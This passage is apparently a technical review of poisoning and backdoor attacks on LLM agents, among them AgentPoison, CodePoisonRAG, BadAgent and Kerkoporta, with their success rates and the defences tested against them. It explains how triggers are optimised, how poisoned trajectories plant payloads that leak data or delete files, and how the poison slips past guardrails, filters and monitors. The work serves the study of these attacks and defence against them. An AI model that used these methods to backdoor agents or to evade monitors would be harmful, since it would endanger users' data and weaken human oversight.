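In AgentPoison, each poisoned record's key is an ordinary request with a trigger phrase inserted, and its value contains the action the attacker wants. If the phrase barely changes a request's embedding vector, the agent might retrieve any of thousands of clean records instead of one of the few poisoned ones. An ordinary request might also bring up a poisoned record, which could expose the attack. The attacker therefore wants a phrase that moves every request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the poisoned keys are its nearest neighbours.

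A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The clean request is at (0.96, 0.28), and adding the trigger moves it to (0.28, 0.96).

| Record | Vector | Similarity to the clean request | Similarity to the triggered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Clean B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
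| Clean C | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Poisoned P | (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Q | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.00 | 0.84 |

A retriever that fetches two records returns A and B for the clean request and P and Q for the triggered one. If the attacker had planted only P, the retriever would have returned B second, giving the model a clean example to follow. If a weaker trigger had moved the request only to (0.6, 0.8), the retriever would have returned B first, with a score of 0.96, and P second, with a score of 0.80.

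### Searching for the trigger

Chen and colleagues look for a trigger t that minimises

−mean ‖E(q ⊕ t) − cₙ‖ + λ · mean ‖E(q ⊕ t) − Ē(t)‖

Here q ⊕ t is a request with the trigger inserted, cₙ is the centre of the nth cluster of clean keys, and Ē(t) is the average vector of the triggered requests. The first term rewards triggered requests for being far from the clean records, the second rewards them for being close together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search also requires that the model be likely to take the attacker's action given the poisoned records, and that the triggered request read naturally, as measured with GPT-2.

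The search starts from phrases that a language model suggests for the task. It then replaces one token at a time, using the encoder's gradients to find promising replacements, and keeps the best few candidates after each round. For a question-answering agent, removing the first term of the formula reduced retrieval success from 65.5% to 25.5%, and removing the second reduced it to 38.6%.

Poisoned records don't have to contain anything false. For a driving agent, Chen and colleagues took real records in which stopping was correct and added the trigger phrase to their keys. Each record is still a sensible example, but together they suggest that the phrase means "stop". For the other two agents, the researchers changed the recorded outputs.

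### Retrieval, action and end effect

The attack targeted three agents. The attacker wanted Agent-Driver, which plans a car's movements, to make a sudden stop; a ReAct agent, which answers questions from the StrategyQA dataset using Wikipedia passages, to give a wrong or useless answer; and EHRAgent, which writes code to query patient records, to delete patient data.

The table averages the published results over two language models and two types of retriever. Retrieval counts as successful only if every fetched record is poisoned. The action rate covers only those successful retrievals, while the end effect covers all triggered tests.

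| Agent | Poisoned records | Retrieval success | Target action after retrieval | End effect | Ordinary accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 20 of about 23,000 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | 87.7% → 87.4% |
| ReAct, StrategyQA | 4 of about 10,000 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 56.2% → 54.5% |
| EHRAgent | 2 of about 700 (0.3%) | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 53.8% → 55.8% |

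Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack has an average success rate above 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of records poisoned. But retrieval success exceeds 80% for only two of the three agents, and the action rate exceeds it for only one. The poisoned share for EHRAgent is about three times the stated limit. On average, the attack achieved its intended end effect in 62.6% of tests. Even with a single poisoned record in the store, retrieval succeeded 62.0% of the time.

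Some of the end effects would probably have happened without the attack. Before the attack, the question-answering agents answered 33% to 53% of questions incorrectly, depending on the setup, so the 68.5% end-effect rate overstates the attack's effect if any wrong answer counts. The results include no rate for these effects without the trigger.

On EHRAgent, with LLaMA3 and one of the retrievers, the optimised trigger made the agent retrieve only poisoned records in 100% of tests, compared with 31.1% for a trigger from the older BadChain attack. Yet both triggers led to deletion in 65.6% of tests. Perhaps one poisoned record among several is enough, in which case optimising the trigger did not help the attacker in this setup.

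### Newer models and the meaning of "persistence"

Feng and colleagues ran AgentPoison and six other attacks on newer models in their BackdoorAgent framework. These are the attack success rates for AgentPoison:

| Model | Writing code | Answering questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% |
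| Qwen3-Max | 84.5% | 45.2% | 82.9% |

The attack still works on better models, at least against agents that write code. In those tests, the payload was a destructive operation such as deleting a database. In a web-shopping task, the same attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 86.7% of tests on Gemini 3 Flash.

Feng and colleagues report "trigger persistence" in GPT-based agents of 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. These figures are average attack success rates, and they match the averages for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini over the three tasks in the table above. They measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how long the trigger stayed in its context or how many steps it affected.

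The ranking of the three stages could also change with a different choice of attacks. The planning figure comes from one attack, BadChain, while the tool figure combines AdvAgent, which succeeded in 79 to 96% of tests, with DemonAgent, which succeeded in 4 to 83%. The averages exclude the web-shopping task, where each of the three memory attacks succeeded in less than 9% of tests on GPT-4o-mini.

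Some of the question-answering results are also hard to reconcile. The attacker wanted a wrong answer, but with PoisonedRAG on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 93.5% of runs and the agent answered correctly in 57.4% of the same runs. Both figures can be true only if the attack was counted as successful in some runs where the final answer was right.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) distinguish persistence from propagation. They plant an instruction in one tool result and let the agent continue with ordinary tasks over many sessions, each with a fresh context. The poison persists if a later session retrieves the entry that first stored it. It propagates if the agent copies it into other entries, for example by carrying out the instruction and saving a record of having done so. Deleting the original entry would stop an attack that only persists, but not one that has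 propagated.

### Poisoned code without a trigger phrase

Code generators with retrieval look up functions similar to the one a programmer asks for and use them as examples. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) attacked such generators in *CodePoisonRAG*. The attacker guesses a task that programmers will request, such as downloading a log file, and publishes an insecure function for it. The attack needs no special trigger phrase because the ordinary request for that task acts as the trigger.

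To build a poisoned function, the attacker starts with a real, secure one and removes its protection while keeping its name, structure and purpose. In one file download function, the researchers replaced the check that confines users to one folder with a call that only trims spaces. They also added a comment to say that the code handles the danger safely. The attacker publishes the function in a public repository or dataset and waits for somebody to build a store that includes it. The attacker needs no access to the victim's store, encoder or model.

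Gadey and colleagues added 85 poisoned functions in Java and C, covering ten kinds of weakness, to a store of 12,053 secure ones. The poisoning rate was 0.7%, but only one poisoned function, about 0.008% of the store, targeted each request. For all 85 requests, the retriever ranked the matching poisoned function in its top three results. CodeGuarder, the defence in the last column, adds security advice to the prompt.

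| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |

When the researchers replaced the poisoned functions with secure counterparts, Code Llama wrote the same kinds of flaw in 25 of 85 cases. The poison therefore added 54 cases, or 64 percentage points, for a total of 79. The false comments contributed little, since the attack succeeded in 77 cases without them. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, with 78 successes.

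Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether each program contained the flaw, and the measured rates depend on the judge. A smaller judge found the flaw in all of Qwen's undefended programs and 61% of the defended ones, while GLM-5.1 found it in 80% and 40%. The three models that wrote the programs were also small and ran with their reasoning modes off, so a large current model might copy the flaw less often or repair it.

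Without a secret trigger phrase, the attacker has less control over who receives the flaw. Gadey and colleagues tried 50 programming requests that they had not targeted. Eight retrieved a poisoned function, and six of those led to flawed code, though the model might have produced some of the flaws without the poisoning. Testers could find the problem with normal requests and a code scanner. They would not find AgentPoison's backdoor this way unless they happened to use its trigger.

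### Access to the store and to the request

AgentPoison requires the attacker to be able to write to the agent's store, which a well-run system would not let outsiders do. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by citing stores hosted by third parties and public sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Their EHRAgent experiment, however, assumes that the attacker can add records to the memory of a hospital's agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this kind of assumption impractical.

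The attacker also needs the encoder's weights to search for a trigger, but keeping the encoder secret offers limited protection because triggers optimised on one public encoder also worked on others, including an OpenAI model available only through an online service.

Getting the trigger into the request may be harder. A doctor has no reason to type a strange phrase into a question about a patient, so the attacker must either send the request or alter it on the way. A language model that rephrases each request before retrieval can also remove the trigger. For EHRAgent with GPT-3.5, rephrasing reduced retrieval success from 98.9% to 34.0% and the end effect from 58.3% to 17.0%. For the driving agent, the end effect fell only from 56.8% to 50.0%, and rephrasing did not help the question-answering agent. EHRAgent's trigger was only two tokens long and had nothing to do with medicine, so the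 rephrasing model probably dropped it.

Write permissions can't fully prevent memory poisoning, because the agent itself has to write to its memory. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent to save harmful reasoning, which it retrieves for later queries. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers claim that over 95% of injections succeed and that over 70% of attacks succeed on most datasets, but they tested it largely under idealised conditions. The attack can reach other users only if they share a memory with the attacker, so giving each user a separate memory should block it.

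Giving each user a separate memory doesn't protect against Yang and colleagues' attack, because the user's own agent reads the poisoned text. An attacker might send a single email claiming that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the memory system saves this as a preference, the agent can apply it to every later invoice. All five memory systems in the study were susceptible, to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

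### Screening records and tracking where they came from

A system can check each record before storing it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this screening in a memory system he helps build and found that it catches hidden instructions better than plain falsehoods. It detects 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless texts that contain suspicious words. Karunanidhi then added 360 simple false statements that contained no instructions or triggers, such as a wrong number of playlists. The screening rejected none of them. They made up 1.2% of the memory, and the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%.

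A filter can't identify a false statement without accurate information to check it against. AgentPoison's driving records would be even harder to catch because the decisions in them are correct, so screening would have to look for the repeated phrase in the records' keys.

Another option is to record the channel each entry came through and rank untrusted entries lower. Karunanidhi's system does this by adding a trust score to the similarity score. At the default setting, trust could outweigh a similarity difference of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 in similarity from being worded like the question, so the defence had no measurable effect.

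A higher trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0% in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy dropped to 4.2%. An agent that gets most of its information from web pages and emails would be in this position. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted entries among those retrieved instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this version.

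Provenance labels also have to stay correct. Karunanidhi describes work by Louck showing that an attacker can make untrusted text look like a trusted record by passing it through the agent's own summary. Every rewritten version must therefore keep the label of the original source.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

The last opportunity to remove a poisoned record comes after retrieval, when the system has to examine only a few texts. *MIND*, by Liu, He and colleagues (2026), is one of the few filters tested against AgentPoison itself. It uses a language model's internal state to compare the user's original request with the agent's situation after reading each retrieved record, and it discards records that seem to divert the agent from the request. On StrategyQA, averaged over four models, it lowered retrieval success from 46.7% to 19.6% and the rate of the target action from 72.8%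 to 33.9%. It also ran 20.6% faster than having a language model audit the records. But the filter learned from examples of AgentPoison attacks, so these figures describe its performance against a familiar attack.

Other filters discard retrieved texts that disagree with most of the others. In tests of *RAGSentinel* (2026) against PoisonedRAG, attack success stayed below 14% with one or two poisoned documents, but with four or more the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Such a filter is poorly suited to stopping AgentPoison, which tries to make every retrieved text a poisoned one, leaving no clean majority. Chen and colleagues designed their strict measure of retrieval success partly with such defences in mind.

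A filter can also search for unnatural wording. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) reports that one such detector had a false positive rate of about 5% or less, but it removed at most 70% of the retrieved poisoned documents when their wording was natural. Chen and colleagues required AgentPoison's trigger to read naturally so that it would evade such filters. A filter that rejected requests with improbable wording lowered the attack's end effect on the driving agent only from 56.8% to 47.2%.

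The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) removes passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention. Its false positive rate averaged 24% on clean retrievals, which reduced accuracy by 4 to 6%. Wrongly removing a passage may be acceptable when ten passages repeat the same fact, but not when the passage is an agent's only record of a patient's allergy.

Published detection rates for these filters may also depend on how the test poison was made. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt one filter, RAGuard, and removed a telltale prefix from the poisoned passages. The retriever still fetched 93% of the passages for their targets, but the share the filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. They also examined 21 evaluations of such defences and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

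None of these measurements covers poisoned code. CodeGuarder leaves the retrieved functions in place, and in Gadey and colleagues' tests 84 of the 85 poisoned functions still reached the model. Stored code is easier to check than stored facts in one way, because a security scanner can examine a function without knowing anything about the outside world. Scanning all 12,138 functions once, before any generator uses them, would probably catch many of the planted flaws, but scanners miss some flaws, and a single function may not show where its input comes from.

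## Agents trained on poisoned records of tool use and web browsing

Deleting a poisoned record from an agent's memory ends most of the record's influence, unless a developer has already trained a model on it, because the effect is then in the model's weights. Developers often train smaller agents on a strong agent's trajectories, so an attacker who gets harmful actions into enough of those trajectories can plant a backdoor in every agent trained on them.

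### Triggers in the request, the environment and the reasoning

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes active attacks from passive ones. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input. In a passive attack, the attacker needs no access to the agent and leaves the trigger where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page.

The team attacked three kinds of agent. The first ran commands on a Linux computer, and a phrase in the user's request made it download and run a malicious program. The second navigated websites and clicked an invisible button whenever a page contained one. The third shopped online and bought the attacker's product whenever it appeared. In a poisoned example for the Linux agent, the model writes that it has detected the trigger, runs the download, and then answers the user's question.

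Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B and two AgentLM models built on Llama 2. All three are open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and newer models have since replaced them. The payload appeared in 85 to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned half of the task data, up to 500 samples. That share is uncertain because the main results are identical to those labeled "100%" in the comparison of poisoning rates. At a 20% poisoning rate, the attack on the Linux agent succeeded in 100% of tests with one adapter training method but only 35% with another.

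Further fine-tuning on clean data made little difference. Average attack success was 94 to 98% before it and 94 to 100% after it.

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) added attacks on the steps between the request and the answer. A trajectory consists of a request q and steps s₁ to sₙ, where each step is a thought and the action that follows from it. A prime marks a step the attacker has altered, and t is the trigger.

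- Query attack: (q + t, s₁, …, sⱼ, s′ⱼ₊₁, …, s′ₙ). The trigger is in the request, and the agent may misbehave from its first step.
- Observation attack: (q, s₁, …, sⱼ, s′ⱼ₊₁, …, s′ₙ). The trigger is in what the agent sees after step j, and the agent behaves normally until then.
- Thought attack: (q, s′₁, …, s′ₙ₋₁, sₙ). The agent takes the attacker's route to a correct final answer.

The researchers tested the query and observation attacks on a shopping agent based on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers if the results included any, even when another product suited the customer better. The clean training data contained 351 shopping trajectories.

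| Poisoned trajectories (share of shopping data) | Query attack success | Observation attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 (1.4%) | 37% | 17% |
| 10 (2.8%) | 51% | 48% |
| 20 (5.4%) | 73% | 49% |
| 30 (7.9%) | 83% | 50% |
| 40 (10.2%) | 100% | 78% |
| 50 (12.5%) | 100% | 78% |

The observation attack was harder to teach. Training on 50 poisoned trajectories raised the share of tests in which the agent chose the brand from 9% to 78%. The attack interfered less with other tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the first step staying normal in every training example.

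In both attacks, customers got purchases that fit their requests less well, as measured by the benchmark's score. A model trained on the same sneaker requests with clean trajectories scored 62 in the query test and 55 in the observation test, while the model trained with 50 poisoned trajectories scored 48 and 40. Scores on requests for other goods did not fall. The customers supplied the trigger themselves by asking for an ordinary product, so the attacker didn't have to do anything after the model's release.

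The researchers tested the thought attack on an agent that could choose among three translation tools. They raised the share of the 80 translation training examples that called one particular tool, up to 100%. The trained agent then used that tool more often and still completed its tasks about as well as a clean one. Whoever runs the tool could read everything users translate with it. None of the poisoned trajectories contains a harmful action, so to detect the attack, a reviewer would have to notice that one tool appears too often.

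An existing detector did poorly on the other two attacks. It measures how far the model's internal state departs from its state on clean examples. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, it caught 4 to 17% of the query attacks and none of the observation attacks. The 17% figure assumes the defender knows which step comes right after the trigger.

### Three entry points

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland* (revised in 2026), compared three ways for an attacker to reach an agent's training:

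- Direct data poisoning: the attacker supplies trajectories, for example as a data vendor.
- A backdoored base model: the attacker publishes a model, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- Environment poisoning: the attacker controls a web page or tool that the data-collecting agent uses, and that agent records the harmful action itself.

The experiments used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. τ-Bench simulates customer service, in which an agent looks up and changes orders through tools. The researchers ran 500 of its retail tasks ten times each, with Qwen2.5-72B as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models on the successful conversations, about 4,000 in total, and tested these models on 115 other retail tasks. WebArena tests agents that operate websites. For this benchmark, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024,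 on about 45,000 single steps, each consisting of a page and the action taken on it. They tested these models on 165 tasks.

The payload sends private information to the attacker's server. On τ-Bench, the trigger for direct poisoning is an official-looking notice in a customer record. When a tool returns the record, the agent passes the customer's details to a second tool, which posts them to a web address. On WebArena, the trigger is a passage about web accessibility in the page's code. A person looking at the page can't see it, but the agent reads it and sends out the user's goal. The agent can then finish the task normally.

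### The number of poisoned samples

On τ-Bench, 20 additional samples turned a backdoor that almost never worked into one that almost always did.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The counts for the two benchmarks are not comparable, because a τ-Bench sample is a whole conversation and a WebArena sample is one step.

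The model probably learned something from the first 80 samples too. If an agent takes the most probable action, the payload can become steadily more probable with no visible effect until it overtakes the normal action. The exact threshold is uncertain, however. The error margins published for τ-Bench match those expected from 345 tests of one trained model (115 tasks, three times each), so they leave out the variation between training runs. In the SilentCall experiments, that variation was very large near the threshold.

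Boisvert and colleagues write in their ethics statement that poisoning 2% of the data can give over 80% success. This holds on WebArena, but on τ-Bench, poisoning 2% of the data (80 samples) gave 1.02% success. They also see their thresholds as consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough. Their experiments can't confirm this for agents, because they didn't vary the amount of clean data.

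Larger models were easier to poison. With 200 poisoned conversations (5%), the attack succeeded in 99.7% of tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in 47.0% on the 3-billion-parameter model. At a 25% poisoning rate, the attack also succeeded in 99.7% of tests on the smallest model.

Model size mattered even more when the researchers gave the retail agents airline tasks, which their training data did not cover. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded in 82.1% of airline tests on the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.0% on the 3-billion-parameter model. At 50%, it succeeded in 98.1% of tests on the larger model and 54.6% on the smaller one.

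Fine-tuning on poisoned data still improved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the rate to 41.7%, but the difference between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance. A developer with only the poisoned dataset would see the improvement but couldn't compare it with the result of clean fine-tuning.

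### Random triggers and other payloads

The wording of the trigger made a large difference on WebArena, where the researchers compared the accessibility text with a string of meaningless request and session identifiers.

| Trigger | Attack success at 5% poison | Attack success at 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Accessibility text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
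| Random identifiers, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random identifiers, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

This seems to contradict the driving experiments, where a rare phrase was the most reliable trigger. Boisvert and colleagues argue that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect them with the payload. Another possible reason is that web pages often contain identifiers that have no bearing on the right action, and a web agent may have learned to ignore them. In either case, an attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will type by accident needs much more poison, which also makes the agent worse at its tasks. With the 100-token random trigger, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 25% cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%.

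The payload also has to be compatible with the user's task. When the researchers trained the agent to navigate to the attacker's website rather than leak data, the attack succeeded in 69% of tests, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A user would soon notice that the agent kept going to the wrong site.

### Poisoning the pages that a data-collecting agent visits

Environment poisoning reaches the smaller agent, the student, through the strong agent that collects its training data, the teacher. The attacker adds two things to a page or tool output that the teacher will read, so that the normal content o becomes

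o† = (o, t, j).

Here t is the trigger and j is a prompt injection that instructs the teacher to take the harmful action a†. If the teacher does so, it records the pair (o†, a†), and the student later learns to respond to o† with a†.

On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools. The tool's output contained an instruction to log the customer's details for compliance reasons, and 200 of the 4,000 collected conversations were poisoned.

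On WebArena, poisoned trajectories had to pass two checks. The researchers followed NNetNav, a published method in which many copies of Llama-3.1-70B explore websites without an assigned task. Every four steps, another copy of the model infers the explorer's goal. A third copy scores how well the actions fit that goal, and only high-scoring trajectories enter the dataset. The final dataset of about 54,000 steps included 1,242 poisoned ones (2.3%), so checking actions against the inferred goal evidently let many leaks through.

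After training, the student model carried out the payload in 100% of triggered tests on τ-Bench and 91.65% on WebArena. The share of ordinary tasks it completed also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

### How this differs from prompt injection

These tests used the teacher's injection text as the student's trigger, so the student might have obeyed it without any poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by giving the student the same text before fine-tuning. It complied in 17% of tests on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so poisoned training added about 83 and 51 percentage points.

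*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from a prompt injection, which supplies the harmful rule each time. By this standard, the trained student is a mixture of the two, because its weights contain a strong tendency to obey one particular injection, but the harmful rule still comes from the injection.

The experiments therefore establish less than the formula for o† suggests. They don't show whether the student would leak data on seeing only t, a harmless-looking cue, without the instructions j. The direct poisoning results show that a model can learn such a cue, but in that setting the attacker could write training examples that left out the instructions. In environment poisoning, the teacher misbehaves only when it sees the instructions, so every poisoned example contains them, and the student may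 learn to depend on them. The researchers also don't report how often a student follows injected instructions after fine-tuning on clean trajectories. Such training teaches the student to act on what tools return, which could by itself make it more likely to obey injected text.

The dependence on j would help defenders. A filter that strips instructions from pages and tool outputs could then stop the attack both while the teacher collects data and while the student is in use. A teacher that resists injections better would also record fewer harmful actions.

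The attack also requires the student agent to encounter the trigger text again after deployment, for instance by returning to the attacker's page or tool. Otherwise, the backdoor does not activate. Such an encounter is more likely if the attacker controls a popular tool than if they control a few obscure web pages.

### Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

To test the second entry point, the researchers fine-tuned heavily poisoned models (with poisoning rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena) on clean data. On τ-Bench, attack success stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the original training dataset with the poison removed.

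The τ-Bench test was fairly mild because its clean training used a tenth of the poisoning learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and made two passes through the data instead of five. The clean WebArena training used learning rates in the same range as the poisoning, so its result is stronger evidence that the backdoor is hard to overwrite. This result is consistent with BadAgent's but differs from that of Zhan and colleagues, whose household agents lost their backdoor after a little clean training. The difference may arise because a fixed passage of text leaves a more durable association than an object that looks different in every picture.

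Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took a model trained on 5% poisoned data and trained it further on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never produced the payload and could not be penalised for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, rewarding only task completion would not have discouraged the model from leaking the data, as long as it then finished the task.

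Boisvert and colleagues suggest scoring each step of a trajectory instead of only the outcome. This could penalise a leak, but only if the trigger appears in the training tasks.

### Guardrail models and the poison they miss

A developer can also screen the trajectories before training. The researchers tried four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

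| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
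| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

The only good result is AprielGuard's on environment poisoning in WebArena, where the injected text is conspicuous. Direct poisoning leaves few signs for a guardrail to detect. Customer-service agents routinely handle addresses and payment details, so a call that sends such data somewhere looks harmful only to a reader who knows that the customer never asked for it.

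GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench conversations because they contain personal data. Its detection rate was lower than its false positive rate partly because the researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the right message.

Even the highest detection rate on τ-Bench would leave too much poison behind. With n poisoned samples and a detection rate d, the number that remains is

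n(1 − d) = 200 × (1 − 0.208) ≈ 158.

In the direct poisoning test, 100 poisoned samples were enough for 97% success. No backdoor formed with 40, so a detector would have to catch 80% of the 200 poisoned samples to get down to that number. A developer who filtered the data with GPT-OSS-Safeguard would also lose about 1,900 of the 3,800 clean conversations, because its false positive rate is 50.3%.

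The same calculation for AprielGuard on WebArena leaves about 381 of 1,242 samples (the researchers give 372). This is above the 225 at which the backdoor first appeared but below the 454 that made it reliable. Both calculations take their thresholds from direct poisoning, which used different triggers, and the researchers report no training run on the filtered data.

A developer could be stricter and discard any conversation that contains a flag. If GPT-OSS-Safeguard flags poisoned conversations about as often as clean ones, this would remove roughly half of each and leave about 100 poisoned ones, which may still be enough for the attack to work.

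Guardrails that monitored the deployed agent and stopped the task when they detected something suspicious were not much more effective. Attack success on the retail tasks stayed at 100% with either LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian in place. LlamaFirewall had the best result on WebArena, where it lowered the success rate of environment poisoning from 91.65% to 84.55%.

### A detector that reads the weights

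The researchers tried a different kind of defence on the backdoored base models. Watch the Weights looks for traces of the fine-tuning itself. It subtracts the model's earlier weights from its current ones,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base,

and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its main components, to find the few directions in which training changed the model most. The detector then measures how strongly the model's activations line up with these directions on known clean examples. Any later task that falls outside the normal range gets a flag. This method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger.

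In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, it flagged every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of benign tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so it did not distinguish attacks from benign tasks on WebArena.

The researchers attribute the detector's poor results to the clean examples that set its normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-calling conversations from another dataset, so airline requests looked abnormal. For WebArena, 10,000 clean trajectories from the same websites didn't help, apparently because they had been collected with a different method. The detector might work for a developer who has clean records of exactly the tasks the agent will do, but the researchers didn't test that case.

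Limits on an agent's permissions can stop an attack that nobody has recognised. An agent that can contact only approved addresses can't post customer data to an unknown server, even if its weights contain a backdoor. Matsuoka notes that a locally run model without network access can't send data out by itself. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects such limits can choose another payload, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved service.

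### Backdoors in coding agents' tool calls

The agents in the two 2024 studies wrote their actions as text, which the surrounding program, or harness, had to interpret. Current coding agents return tool calls in a fixed format, and the formats are similar enough across harnesses that one backdoored model can cause harm in several of them. Syros and colleagues designed their 2026 attack, Kerkoporta, for these agents.

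The researchers had a large Qwen3.5 model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code, then edited copies of some trajectories and trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on the resulting data. The trigger is a made-up keyword that reaches the agent as a file name in a directory listing or as text inside a file. An attacker therefore has to get such a file into a project the victim works on. The payload wipes the working directory, installs a program that reports the user's later commands, or opens the machine to remote control.

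At the higher of the two poisoning rates, the attackers used about 1,200 poisoned trajectories, far more than the 100 that were enough on τ-Bench. These tasks are longer than those in τ-Bench, and the researchers measured success on unfamiliar repositories instead of new tasks of the same kind.

Each poisoned trajectory needs another turn after the payload call, in which the model acknowledges it and moves on. If the example stopped at the call, the model would not learn to end its turn, and the harness could repeat the call forever.

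The reasoning in the poisoned examples also includes statements that the trigger is present and that the model will produce the payload, much like the Linux example in BadAgent. Removing these statements cut the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 0% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model still produced the payload in 60.9% of tests on familiar kinds of task, so it had learned a backdoor that did not carry over to unfamiliar repositories.

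Because of this dependence, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could stop the call before the harness executes it, but the main experiments include no such monitor. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless, and suggest attackers could extend Kerkoporta in the same way.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, and a short phase of reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. The scores are averages over the tasks in two programming benchmarks and include attempts that timed out.

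| Model and benchmark | Clean model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

On these overall scores, the backdoored models outperform the clean baseline in one case of four, although the researchers say in their abstract that such models can outperform it. Much of the remaining loss comes from timeouts, because the poisoned models reason at greater length. Attack success on the 9-billion-parameter model barely changed during reinforcement learning, from 84.1% to 83.8%, which agrees with the τ-Bench result.

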